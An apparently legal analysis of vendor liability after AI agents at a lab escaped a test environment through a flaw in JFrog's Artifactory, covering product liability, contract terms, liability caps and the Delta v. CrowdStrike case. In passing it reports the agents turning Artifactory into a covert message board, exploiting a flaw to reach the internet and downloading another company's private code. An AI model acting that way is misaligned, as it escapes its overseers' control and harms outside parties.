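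JFrog would argue that software is not a product. The Restatement Third defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, and counts other things as products only if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Judges have been reluctant to apply strict liability to information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court in California held that the book's contents were not a product. But the court suggested in passing that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

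Recent decisions have developed that distinction between content and function. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a teenager who killed himself after becoming dependent on conversations with chatbots. A federal judge in Florida held that the Character.AI app was a product where his mother's claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions in it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

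Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as confirming that courts are extending to AI the approach they developed for social media. In one example of that approach, a federal judge in California examined social media platforms feature by feature in 2023 and held that some features could support product claims. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes the same trend and includes ride-hailing apps. McWaters and Stubblefield, lawyers at a defence firm, also find in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) that courts are applying terms like "defect" and "design choices" to AI.

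The law professor Eric Goldman is more doubtful, and warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. His caution is sensible, since at that stage the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. Courts also still disagree, and in 2023 a California trial judge decided that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

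Artifactory seems easier to call a product than a chatbot does. Hugging Face would be complaining about software that failed to restrict what its users could do, not about ideas or expression. OpenAI also ran its own copy, which makes the transaction look more like a sale of goods than use of JFrog's cloud version would. In the Florida case *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), the judge treated an app as a product even though the plaintiff was a stranger to the software. He had been hit by a Lyft driver and blamed the app for distracting the driver. But he had suffered bodily injury, and courts may hesitate to go as far for a company whose servers needed rebuilding.

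### Design defects, coding mistakes and warnings

California recognises several kinds of defect. A maker's ignorance of the flaw is a good defence to some defect claims but almost irrelevant to others.

| Kind of claim | What it turns on | Does the maker's ignorance of the flaw help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Whether the product differs from what its maker intended | No |
| Design defect, by users' expectations | Whether it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Hardly |
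| Design defect, by risks and benefits | Whether the design's benefits outweigh its dangers | Only as evidence that a safer design was not feasible |
| Failure to warn | Whether the maker knew, or could have known, of the danger | Yes, unless experts could have discovered the flaw |

The two tests for design come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a Supreme Court of California case about a loader that injured its operator. The court also held that once the victim shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule could help Hugging Face a great deal, because in an ordinary negligence case it would have to use records that JFrog controls to prove that JFrog's engineers had been careless.

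The same court later limited the expectations test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Few jurors know how safely a package proxy should behave, so a judge would probably use the risk-benefit test. Most other states are stricter with victims and require them to identify a reasonable alternative design.

Manufacturing defect would be the victim's most attractive theory, because the maker is liable however careful it was. The usual example is a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. Software has no obvious equivalent because every customer gets an identical copy, so lawyers tend to treat bugs as design problems. But *Barker* also covers a product that differs from "the manufacturer's intended result". If JFrog's engineers meant to require an administrator's permission for some action and a coding mistake let anyone do it, Artifactory arguably differed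 from what JFrog intended. Musser accepts that literal coding errors, such as typing mistakes, are more like product malfunctions. Treating every coding error this way would make vendors strictly liable for most security flaws, so judges would probably resist doing so.

### Component parts and expert buyers

Artifactory was one component of OpenAI's test environment, and the maker of a sound component is usually not liable if someone else builds a dangerous system with it. Under the Restatement Third, the maker is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in integrating it into a system and doing so made the system defective.

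In 2026, agents used a shared credential to turn Artifactory into a message board. Under this rule, JFrog should not have to pay for that, because the agents exploited no flaw and any defect lay in the system that OpenAI had built. The rule does not protect JFrog from liability for the escape on July 8 of that year, because the agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory itself.

Hugging Face would find it hard to show that JFrog helped build the test environment. In *Garcia*, the judge let the mother sue Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had contributed AI technology to the chatbot and that the chatbot's maker could not have built or run it without Google's cloud computing. JFrog sold a standard product. Its work with OpenAI's security teams would count only if its staff had helped design the containment, and nothing published so far suggests that they did.

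JFrog might also point to OpenAI's expertise. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician inhaled toxic gas after heating pipes that contained refrigerant. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer need not warn trained professionals about dangers already known in their profession. OpenAI certainly knew that a package proxy has to reach the internet. But the case doesn't help JFrog with a flaw that OpenAI had no way of knowing about.

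### A package cache and an agent sandbox

The vendor's promises and the product's intended use affect nearly all of these arguments. Suppose one vendor sells a package cache to thousands of ordinary companies and promises faster, more reliable downloads, while another sells a sandbox and advertises that it will contain AI agents. A lab tests a hacking model behind each product, an unknown flaw lets the model out, and the model physically ruins a stranger's equipment, so nobody disputes that the harm is property damage.

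The sandbox vendor would have trouble denying that it owed the victim a duty. Its product exists to keep dangerous software away from outsiders, so it would struggle to argue that harm to outsiders was unexpected. The victim could also rely on section 324A of the Restatement Second, which California courts follow. Under that section, a company that undertakes services for a customer can owe a duty to third parties if it should recognise that the services are necessary for their protection. The vendor would argue that it sold a product, not a service. That argument is less convincing if it also monitors or keeps updating the sandbox. The cache vendor has undertaken only to deliver packages. Its position is closer to Apple's in *Modisette*, although a flaw in its own code makes it more exposed to liability than Apple was.

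For the defect itself, suppose that either vendor could halve the risk of an escape or intrusion by redesigning its product, at a cost of $3 million a year. These figures are invented:

- The sandbox vendor has 20 labs as customers. Each has a 2% chance a year of an escape that costs outsiders $20 million, so the expected loss is $8 million. The redesign would prevent $4 million of it and is worth the money.
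- The cache vendor has two labs as customers, with the same chance of the same loss. Their expected loss is $800,000, and the redesign would prevent only $400,000 of it.
- The cache vendor also has 5,000 ordinary customers. If each has a 0.2% chance a year of an intrusion that costs outsiders $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million. The redesign would prevent another $5 million.

JFrog can't defend Artifactory's design merely by saying that it never meant the product to contain an AI model. Companies of all kinds rely on a package cache to keep intruders out of their software, and a flaw that helped OpenAI's agents might have helped a human criminal too. JFrog should change the design because of ordinary hackers, even though it could reasonably keep it if AI labs were the only concern.

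The cache vendor can more easily defend a claim that it failed to warn customers. It might only need to tell them in its manual not to use the cache as a security barrier, which a lab's engineers should know anyway. The sandbox vendor has to say more specifically what it has tested, such as which models it used and whether it tried to stop agents working together. A vague disclaimer would not help it much if its advertising promised full containment. With either product, the victim must also show that a better warning would have changed what the lab did. That would be difficult against JFrog, since OpenAI restarted its tests after its own agents had shown it what could go wrong.

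In California, the victim may be able to sue over the sandbox vendor's false advertising without having seen it. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for a former employee despite knowing of complaints about his sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old student there accused him of molesting her. The state's Supreme Court let her sue the officials, even though she had never read the references, because the school that hired him had relied on them. A victim of the AI model could likewise argue that the lab relied on the vendor's false assurance. But the case concerned misleading statements that created a risk of physical injury, and it would be harder to sue a vendor that honestly believed its advertisement.

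The cache vendor made no promise about containment for the lab to rely on. Even a lab with a purpose-built sandbox would be unwise to depend on that product alone. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw-finding AI system that runs behind several layers of containment, including virtual machines and limits on outgoing network traffic.

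In July JFrog was much closer to the cache vendor, but that may change. JFrog now knows that at least one lab has used Artifactory as part of a barrier, and since the escape it has promised OpenAI and other customers "the best hardened version" of the product. If another model gets out through Artifactory, JFrog will find it much harder to argue that it did not foresee this use.

### Whether "nobody knew" is still a good defence

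JFrog's ignorance of the flaw helps its defense only if a reasonable vendor would not have known about it either. This used to be easy to show, because finding a subtle flaw took a skilled person a long time. AI models have made it much easier. In June 2025, more than a year before the escape, OpenAI announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that its systems had already found zero-days in other companies' software and that it expected them to find more.

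In two months, Unit 42's system examined 3,915 open-source projects and found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities, 99.4% of them previously unreported. Large programs had the most. The 14 projects in Java and related languages averaged 127 flaws each, and Artifactory runs on Java. Older automated tools are best at finding crashes and memory errors, but those made up only about 8% of the findings. Many of the others were logic errors, such as faulty permission checks. A vendor that had used only the older tools could have tested its product thoroughly and still missed these logic errors.

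Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such flaws, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But its system had to prove each flaw by triggering it in a clean environment, so the count is hard to dismiss. JFrog has the source code of its own product and could have run a similar search. It has called AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines", though it wrote that after the escape.

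JFrog's best reply is that OpenAI's agents had resources no vendor could match, including an unreleased prototype with no safety filters. JFrog also cites the 3 million GPU hours behind the incident, which would cost $6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But JFrog gives those hours for the full chain of events, so they overstate what finding one flaw in Artifactory would have cost. Unit 42 also reports that nearly every model it tried could find real vulnerabilities, including models that anyone can download.

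Even if JFrog had scanned Artifactory carefully with a good model, it might still have missed the July 8 flaw. In Unit 42's comparison across 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 flaws, while the least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model had found. Together those two models found at least 328 flaws, so the most productive one missed at least 28% of them. In negligence, the possibility of a miss would be a strong argument that JFrog's failure to scan had not caused the break-in.

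OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory installation on July 5 and 6 and would probably have installed any fix JFrog had released by then. If vendors should have started scanning with AI after Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, JFrog had about three months to find the flaw among perhaps hundreds of others and repair it. If OpenAI's announcement in June 2025 was warning enough, JFrog had almost 13 months. A jury might excuse a vendor for failing to fix the flaw in three months, but would be much less likely to do so if the vendor had 13.

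## What the lab can recover from the vendor under their contract

OpenAI can sue JFrog for breach of contract without proving carelessness, which puts it in a better starting position than Hugging Face. It must show that JFrog broke a promise and caused a loss that the contract allows OpenAI to recover. But under JFrog's standard terms, OpenAI would probably get a repaired product and no money.

OpenAI's contract with JFrog is not public, and a customer of its size may well have negotiated its own terms. If it did not, the best guide to the terms is JFrog's *Subscription Agreement – Self-Hosted*, which covers customers that run Artifactory on their own machines. JFrog last updated this agreement on December 2, 2025 and still had it posted in April 2026, so that version was probably in force in July. For American customers, California law governs the agreement, and any lawsuit must be brought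 in a northern California court.

### The promise JFrog makes and the remedy for breaking it

JFrog promises that its platform "will operate substantially in accordance with the functional specifications in the Documentation". The Documentation is the technical manuals on its website, so a claim would depend on how they describe permissions. If they list an action as administrator-only and a flaw let OpenAI's agents perform it, Artifactory did not work as described.

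JFrog would stress the word "substantially", because Artifactory kept storing and delivering packages. It would also cite its disclaimer of any promise that the product will "be secure" or "error-free". But the disclaimer makes an exception for promises elsewhere in the agreement, so it should not override a specific description of who can do what. OpenAI probably has the better argument on this point.

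Two of the warranty's exclusions could hurt OpenAI's claim. The warranty does not cover problems caused by the customer's own configuration, or problems that occur while the customer is using the product contrary to the manuals. If OpenAI had switched on Anonymous Access, JFrog would rely on both exclusions. A third exclusion, for errors that an available update would have fixed, does not apply to the flaw of July 8, because JFrog had not yet released a fix.

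Even if OpenAI proved a breach, its "sole and exclusive remedy" would be for JFrog to repair the error within 30 days of verifying it. If JFrog left a material breach uncorrected for 30 days after written notice, OpenAI could also end the contract and get back the fees for the unused months.

JFrog may well have met that deadline. The July 15 fix was in time if it repaired the flaw that OpenAI had reported. JFrog fixed another flaw 34 days after agents began exploiting it, but the date when JFrog verified that flaw is not public. If JFrog repaired everything on time, it owes nothing under the warranty for what the agents did before the repairs.

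### Warranties that the law adds

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted, adds two relevant promises to a sale even if the seller never wrote them down. The implied warranty of merchantability is a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. The implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose is a promise that they are fit for the buyer's special purpose. It applies only if the seller had reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer was relying on the seller's skill or judgment. If a customer asks a shop for shoes to climb a mountain and takes the pair the shop recommends, ordinary walking shoes would satisfy the first warranty but not the second.

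A flaw that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers might make a package store unmerchantable, since companies also rely on it for security, though buyers know that complex software has bugs. Containing a hacking model is a special purpose, so it falls under the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. JFrog may have had reason to know of that purpose from its work with OpenAI's security staff, but OpenAI has expert engineers and would struggle to show that it relied on JFrog's judgment. A lab that bought a purpose-built sandbox would not need the fitness warranty, because containment is a sandbox's ordinary purpose.

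Sellers can disclaim the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness. Under Article 2, a disclaimer of merchantability must use that word and, if written, be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness must be written and conspicuous. JFrog names both warranties in capital letters. It also supplies the platform "as is", a phrase that usually excludes implied warranties by itself. A court would very likely enforce this disclaimer against a business customer.

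A vendor finds it harder to disclaim an express warranty. If a sandbox vendor describes its product as able to contain AI agents, and that description becomes part of the basis of the bargain, a general disclaimer normally does not cancel it. But a clause making the written contract the complete agreement, like the one in JFrog's terms, can keep a salesperson's earlier assurances out of the case. A lab relying on a claim in a brochure should have the vendor repeat it in the contract.

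### Whether Article 2 covers licensed software

Article 2 was written for goods, which it defines as movable things. Its warranties refer to sales, in which the buyer becomes the owner. JFrog's customers download software for a limited term and JFrog keeps ownership of it, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not buy goods.

Courts have usually been more flexible. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court compared a program to music, which becomes a saleable good when recorded on a disc. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that Article 2 covered software for medical laboratories even though the deal included training, repairs and upgrades, because those services were incidental to the software. Artifactory doesn't come on a disc, but a copy that OpenAI installed on its own machines is closer to a good than JFrog's cloud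 service would be.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for software contracts, was meant to replace this patchwork, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Some vendors still exclude it by name. The uncertainty over whether Article 2 applies matters less to OpenAI because JFrog has disclaimed the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness that Article 2 would provide.

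### When a repair remedy fails

Article 2 would give OpenAI one argument against the repair clause. If circumstances cause a limited remedy to "fail of its essential purpose", the buyer can use the ordinary remedies, including damages. This usually happens when the seller cannot or will not make the product work. In *RRX*, the seller had promised to correct bugs but never delivered a working system. The Ninth Circuit held that the seller's failure was so fundamental that the buyer could recover consequential damages despite the contract's limits.

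Courts generally ask whether the seller fixed the product within a reasonable time, and JFrog's fixes came in days or weeks. OpenAI would have to argue that a repair is useless to a customer whose model has already escaped. That is common sense, but a promise to repair does not undo past harm in any other industry either.

Even if a court accepted this argument, it might still enforce the limits on liability against OpenAI. In *S.M. Wilson v. Smith International* (1978), also under California law, a tunnelling machine performed badly and the seller failed to repair it properly. The Ninth Circuit held that the repair remedy had failed but still enforced a separate clause excluding consequential damages, because two businesses of similar bargaining power had agreed to divide the risk that way. JFrog's agreement goes further by providing that its limits on liability apply even if a remedy fails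 of its essential purpose.

OpenAI might instead bring a claim outside the warranty, based on JFrog's statement in the agreement that it maintains security measures "in accordance with generally recognized industry practices for similar services". The repair-only clause does not cover that statement. OpenAI could argue that by 2026 those practices included scanning code with AI models. JFrog would answer that the statement concerns how it runs its own services, not the quality of code that customers host. The wording favours JFrog, but this is one of the few ways OpenAI could recover money under the standard terms.

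### Excluded losses and the one-year cap

JFrog and its customer each give up claims for "indirect, incidental, consequential, special, or exemplary" loss, whether they sue in contract or tort. The Supreme Court of California explained the difference between direct and consequential losses in *Lewis Jorge Construction v. Pomona Unified School District* (2004), after a school district had wrongly dismissed a builder. Direct losses follow naturally and necessarily from the breach, while consequential losses depend on the injured party's particular circumstances. The profits the builder might have earned on future contracts were consequential.

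The contract would exclude most of OpenAI's losses. It excludes lost revenue and damage to reputation, so OpenAI could not recover compensation for the delay to Astra. Courts usually treat a buyer's liability to a third party as consequential loss too, so OpenAI could not expect JFrog to reimburse a payment it made to Hugging Face. The cost of investigating the escape and rebuilding Artifactory might count as direct loss, but JFrog would argue that it was incidental. The clearest direct loss is the difference between what Artifactory was worth and what it would have been worth without the flaw, which can hardly be much more than the fee.

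Whatever remains is subject to a cap equal to the fees for the 12 months before the event that led to the claim. For features still in beta testing, the cap is $50. The cap has four exceptions:

- either party's duties to defend and indemnify the other
- the customer's breach of the restrictions on its licence
- fees that the customer owes JFrog
- liability that the law does not allow anyone to limit, which may include liability for gross negligence, an issue in Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike

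Under the second exception, a customer that misuses Artifactory has uncapped liability to JFrog, while JFrog's liability for a dangerous flaw is capped at a year's fees. The exceptions remove the cap but not the exclusion of consequential loss, so JFrog could not recover from OpenAI for damage to its own reputation.

Kolochenko, the lawyer quoted by Lyons, thinks a company whose AI-powered security tool causes damage would have a "tiny" chance of recovering from the AI vendor, because of disclaimers and liability limits. He was discussing a different kind of vendor, but JFrog's agreement contains the same kinds of clauses.

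### Indemnities for intellectual property

An indemnity would help OpenAI more than a warranty because indemnities are meant to cover claims by outsiders. But JFrog's indemnity covers only claims that its platform infringes or misappropriates intellectual property, such as a rival's claim that JFrog copied its code. JFrog will defend the customer against those claims and pay any damages. The indemnity does not cover a claim that a flaw in Artifactory let an AI model break into somebody's servers.

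The customer's indemnity to JFrog is slightly broader. OpenAI has to defend JFrog if an outsider alleges that OpenAI's use of the platform "infringes, misappropriates, or violates any third-party proprietary rights". Lawyers also use "misappropriate" for the theft of trade secrets, and the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face sued JFrog over those repositories, JFrog might ask OpenAI to pay for its defence, with no cap.

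OpenAI would reply that the clause concerns software that customers store in Artifactory, and that the agents took the code from Hugging Face's systems, not by using JFrog's platform. That is the more natural reading. Under that reading, a demand based on an ordinary negligence claim by Hugging Face would also fail, because the claim would not concern proprietary rights. But a lab negotiating a contract could remove the doubt with a few words in the clause.

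### Older, negotiated and competing terms

The date OpenAI subscribed could matter, because JFrog has rewritten its terms several times. The previous self-hosted version is dated May 12, 2025 (JFrog, 2025). JFrog's *Self Hosted Terms and Conditions* (2023) said that the company's security measures would "ensure the security and integrity of the JFrog Platform" to the extent commercially and reasonably feasible. That sentence would help OpenAI much more than the vaguer one in the current agreement. The 2023 terms also let the winner of a lawsuit recover its lawyers' fees.

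In 2023 the cap did not apply to breaches of confidentiality, an exception that customers can try to use after a data breach. JFrog has since removed the exception, and now provides that a claim over a security incident is not a confidentiality claim. The change probably makes little difference to OpenAI, since it hosted Artifactory itself and JFrog did not hold the secrets that agents read. A customer that signed up under the 2023 terms might not be able to rely on them anyway, because they let JFrog make changes without the customer's agreement.

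A customer that combines self-hosted software with JFrog's cloud service would sign a separate agreement, but its warranty, cap and indemnities are essentially the same.

The terms of CloudBees, which sells tools for building and releasing software, are no more generous. CloudBees caps its liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It also explicitly excludes losses from "failure of security mechanisms", which would give a lab in OpenAI's position even less basis for a claim. Customers must bring any claim within 12 months, the shortest period that Article 2 allows. CloudBees says its fees reflect this division of risk, which is a fair point because a vendor with more liability would charge more.

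Large customers can get better terms. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, bought a three-year cloud subscription from JFrog that began in September 2025. Its *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services*, which is on the government's form, caps each side's liability at 125% of the charges. If the fees are the same every year, that cap equals 3.75 years' fees, compared with one year's under the standard terms. JFrog also agreed to compensate HMRC for breaches of the clause on data protection and security, up to a separate limit that is redacted in the published copy.

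HMRC still cannot recover indirect losses, and the published copy of its contract does not show special terms that override the standard ones. The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect because JFrog runs the cloud service and can control its security, while OpenAI ran Artifactory itself. But JFrog has accepted more responsibility for security when an important customer asked for it, so OpenAI may not have signed the standard form.

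### A worked example of the cap

Suppose a lab pays its vendor $1 million a year. This would make it an important customer, since JFrog (2026) reported only 97 customers above that level. A model escapes through a flaw in the vendor's product. The lab pays the victim $20 million and spends $2 million on lawyers to handle the claim and $3 million cleaning up its own systems, for a total loss of $25 million. These figures are invented, except for JFrog's customer count.

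The first row of the table applies if the lab can claim only under the warranty. The other rows apply if the lab has proved some other breach and the court treats the cost of the clean-up as a direct loss.

| Contract terms | Lab recovers | Lab bears |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, repair only | $0 | $25 million |
| Standard terms, claim outside the warranty | $1 million | $24 million |
| Cap of 125% of three years' fees | $3 million | $22 million |
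| Standard cap, plus an indemnity for outsiders' claims up to $10 million | $11 million | $14 million |
| Standard cap, plus an unlimited indemnity for outsiders' claims | $23 million | $2 million |

In the third row, the cap is $3.75 million, but the lab recovers only $3 million because the exclusion of indirect loss still bars recovery of the other $22 million, which it spent on the victim's claim. Raising the cap further would not help. A lab that wants protection against outsiders' claims has to negotiate an indemnity or a clause that treats payments to outsiders as direct loss.

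The indemnity also needs to cover the lab's own negligence expressly. In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), the Supreme Court of California explained that an indemnity that does not mention the protected party's own negligence may cover passive negligence, such as failing to notice a danger, but generally does not cover active negligence. Restarting the tests on July 7 looks like active negligence. Without express wording, a lab in OpenAI's position could negotiate the unlimited indemnity in the last row and still recover nothing under it.

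A vendor might agree to pay only for its own share of the fault. If that share were 30%, it would pay $6.6 million of the $22 million. With the $1 million for the clean-up, the lab would recover $7.6 million.

### Whether the hacking tests broke OpenAI's own promises

Assuming OpenAI accepted JFrog's standard terms, it also promised not to "breach, bypass, or otherwise interfere with" the platform's security features, or allow any third party to do so. It also agreed to follow JFrog's *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2025. The policy forbids hacking, bypassing security measures and, specifically, using artificial intelligence "to exploit vulnerabilities".

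Those words describe what OpenAI's agents did to Artifactory. OpenAI would say it never told them to attack Artifactory and was using the product only to supply packages, but breach of contract does not usually require intent. JFrog would argue that the agents were OpenAI's tools, so their use of the platform was OpenAI's use. If JFrog could show that the agents had harmed it, Section 1714.46 might also prevent OpenAI from blaming their autonomy.

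JFrog could argue in the alternative that OpenAI allowed the misuse. This argument is weak for the first compromise in June, because a company can hardly allow something it doesn't know about. It is stronger for July 8, because OpenAI knew about the June compromise by then.

The agreement also requires the customer to "monitor and ensure that no person or entity" uses the platform without the right permissions. Read literally, this clause would make the customer responsible for flaws that only JFrog could find. A court would probably resist that reading, because California judges can interpret unclear wording against the company that drafted it.

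If JFrog sued OpenAI, OpenAI could cite JFrog's public statements to argue that JFrog had consented. After the escape, JFrog wrote that the two companies' teams "collaborate continuously to identify and patch vulnerabilities", and promised to work with "any security or red team that brings us an issue". JFrog would look inconsistent if it welcomed such reports and then sued the customer that sent them.

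Under the agreement, however, JFrog can waive a right only in a signed document. California courts sometimes find that a party waived such a clause through its conduct, but OpenAI would need evidence of what JFrog knew and accepted before July. Agreeing to receive reports of flaws is also different from agreeing to let unsupervised agents exploit them to reach the internet.

Other vendors deal with testing more directly. Atlassian's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans probing its systems for vulnerabilities, except in security assessments that Atlassian expressly permits. Cockroach Labs' *Acceptable Use Policy* bans vulnerability scans and penetration tests of its database service but allows some testing of a customer's own use. A lab could ask a containment vendor for a similar exception written for AI agents.

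If OpenAI breached these restrictions, it would lose its warranty for any problem that occurred during the misuse, and JFrog could end the contract immediately. OpenAI's liability would also be unlimited, but JFrog would have trouble proving a large loss. The contract excludes damage to JFrog's reputation, and the main direct cost was probably the time engineers spent on emergency fixes for flaws that JFrog needed to repair anyway. These clauses would be more useful to JFrog as a defence than as a reason to sue.

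### Terms a lab could ask for

A lab buying software for its next hacking test could try to negotiate several changes:

- The order form could state that the lab will use the product to help contain models with hacking ability. Under JFrog's agreement, the order form overrides the standard terms. The statement would make an escape foreseeable to the vendor and support a claim that the product was unfit for that purpose, as long as the vendor also dropped its disclaimer of fitness.
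- The vendor could give a narrow containment warranty. It might promise that, in a specified configuration, a user without administrator rights cannot make the product connect to any address outside an approved list. The lab's engineers could test that promise, whereas "no model will escape" is too vague to test and too broad for any sensible vendor to accept.
- The vendor could promise to scan every release with a capable AI model, to warn the lab within a day of learning about a serious flaw, and to provide an emergency fix within a set number of days.
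- The vendor could permit the tests in writing, and agree that an agent's unplanned attack on the product does not breach the customer's licence.
- The contract could set a higher cap for security failures and include an indemnity for outsiders' claims that expressly covers the lab's own negligence.

A vendor would probably accept the promises about scanning and warnings most readily, because it can keep them through its own effort. A single unknown flaw could put it in breach of the containment warranty, however careful it had been. It might also refuse to acknowledge the intended use, because a victim could quote the acknowledgment to show that the vendor had foreseen harm to outsiders.

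The indemnity is the hardest term to get a vendor to accept. If the chance of an escape is 2% a year, covering the $22 million in the example would cost the vendor an average of $440,000 a year, or 44% of its fee. At 30%, the figure used earlier for a lab that has already had an escape, the average would be $6.6 million. The vendor can't easily tell which kind of lab it is dealing with, because the lab decides how capable the model is, how long the test runs and whether anyone watches it. A lab with a full indemnity would also have less reason to pay $300,000 for a second barrier.

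One flaw can also affect many customers at once. If ten of them each claimed $22 million, the total would be $220 million, more than JFrog's revenue of $163.8 million in the second quarter of 2026. An ordinary package vendor could reasonably refuse to take that risk just to serve one or two AI labs.

A sandbox vendor has more reason to negotiate, because its customers are paying for containment and a competitor might offer a better promise. The lab should still check that the vendor could afford to keep its promise, since an unlimited indemnity from a small company with $5 million of insurance and few other assets may be worth only about $5 million. Under JFrog's agreement, each side can ask to see the other's insurance certificate.

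## When a customer can get past the liability cap

A court may refuse to enforce the cap if the vendor was grossly negligent, lied to the customer or broke a legal duty that exists apart from the contract. Delta Air Lines is making all of these arguments against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update grounded much of the airline in 2024. Delta wants at least $500 million, and CrowdStrike says it owes less than $10 million.

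### The outage and the contract

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for some 1.3 million people, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta puts its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

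According to the article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, the companies' June 2022 contract capped each side's liability at twice the fees for the subscription term and excluded lost revenue and other consequential loss, but neither limit applied to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, predicts in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* that any claims that succeed will be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars". If he is right about the cap, Delta paid less than $5 million for the term and could recover less than 2% of its loss under the cap.

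The exception for gross negligence is valuable to Delta even if its claim is weak, because a 5% chance of recovering $500 million is worth $25 million on average, at least two and a half times the cap. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on October 25, 2024. The same day, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to rule that the contract limited its liability.

### The claims that survived in May 2025

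On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss. At that stage she had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, and Georgia's rules let her dismiss a claim only if it was certain to fail.

| Claim | What Delta alleges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing and sent it to everyone at once | Continues |
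| Computer trespass | CrowdStrike installed the update although Delta had opted out of automatic updates | Continues |
| Fraud over a "back door" | CrowdStrike falsely promised not to create an unauthorised way into Delta's systems | Continues |
| Fraud before the contract | CrowdStrike misled Delta before June 30, 2022 | Dismissed |
| Product liability and unfair business practices | Falcon was defective, and CrowdStrike dealt with Delta deceptively | Delta withdrew both before the ruling |

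In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even the slight care that a careless person would take. Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had "tested the July update on one computer before its deployment", as Stempel reported for Reuters. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said publicly the company did something "horribly wrong".

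The missing test is much better evidence than the apology, because an ordinary mistake can also have horrible results. But CrowdStrike has blamed the outage on a flaw in its test software, according to a caption in ASIS International's *Delta Air Lines Launches Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike Over July Outage*. If so, CrowdStrike did run some kind of check. A jury could find that CrowdStrike was careless to trust one automated check without finding that it took no care at all.

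The trespass claim depends on whether CrowdStrike's contractual permission to enter Delta's systems to provide its service covered an update that Delta says it had declined. Ellerbe held that Delta had "sufficiently alleged" that CrowdStrike knew it lacked permission. The claim helps Delta because a knowing trespass is hard to describe as a mere breach of contract, and it might also count as wilful misconduct under the exception to the cap.

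Delta had the least success with its claims about what CrowdStrike allegedly told it before they signed the contract. In Georgia, a customer that keeps a contract instead of cancelling it is normally bound by a clause stating that the contract is the complete agreement, which prevents the customer from relying on earlier promises. Delta still uses Falcon, the CrowdStrike software it bought. California courts are more willing to hear evidence that a vendor lied to get a customer to sign, even if the contract has such a clause.

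### Why the economic loss rule matters between contracting parties

The economic loss rule mainly keeps liability to strangers such as Hugging Face from spreading without limit, but between a vendor and its customer it serves to hold them to their bargain. A customer whose loss is purely financial generally has to sue under the contract and accept the limits it agreed to. In 1986, for example, the US Supreme Court refused to let companies that had chartered oil tankers sue in tort over turbines that had damaged only themselves, because warranty law already covered products that failed to work properly.

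Without this rule, a customer could avoid almost any cap by describing a broken promise as negligence. CrowdStrike accused Delta of doing that, and Ellerbe was largely sympathetic to the accusation. Delta argued that applying the rule would defeat what the parties had intended. Ellerbe replied that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have clearly avoided the rule if they had wanted to, and that Delta's interpretation "would eviscerate" the rule.

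The usual exceptions cover lies and breaches of duties that the law imposes on everyone. Delta's trespass claim fits easily, since people have a right to keep others out of their computers even without a contract. Its surviving fraud claim also fits fairly well. Its gross negligence claim is more doubtful because CrowdStrike was updating Delta's computers only because of the contract, and a court could still decide that most of the loss belongs in a contract claim.

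Delta may have a simpler argument. It is also suing for breach of contract, and it could argue that CrowdStrike's breach was grossly negligent. The contract's exception for gross negligence would then remove the cap and the exclusion of consequential loss, and Delta would not need tort law. This depends on the exception's exact wording, but it seems closer to what the parties agreed than Carlinsky's position is.

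Commentators disagree about how much of Delta's case survived the ruling. Stempel reported that Delta could pursue "much of its lawsuit", but according to Transportation Today, Ellerbe threw out most of it. Delta clearly won the right to continue with its most important claims, but Ellerbe's comments on the economic loss rule make it less certain that those claims will bring in much money.

### The case since the ruling

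The case is now in a court division for business disputes. In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike told investors that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, was still under way. No court had yet decided whether the company was grossly negligent.

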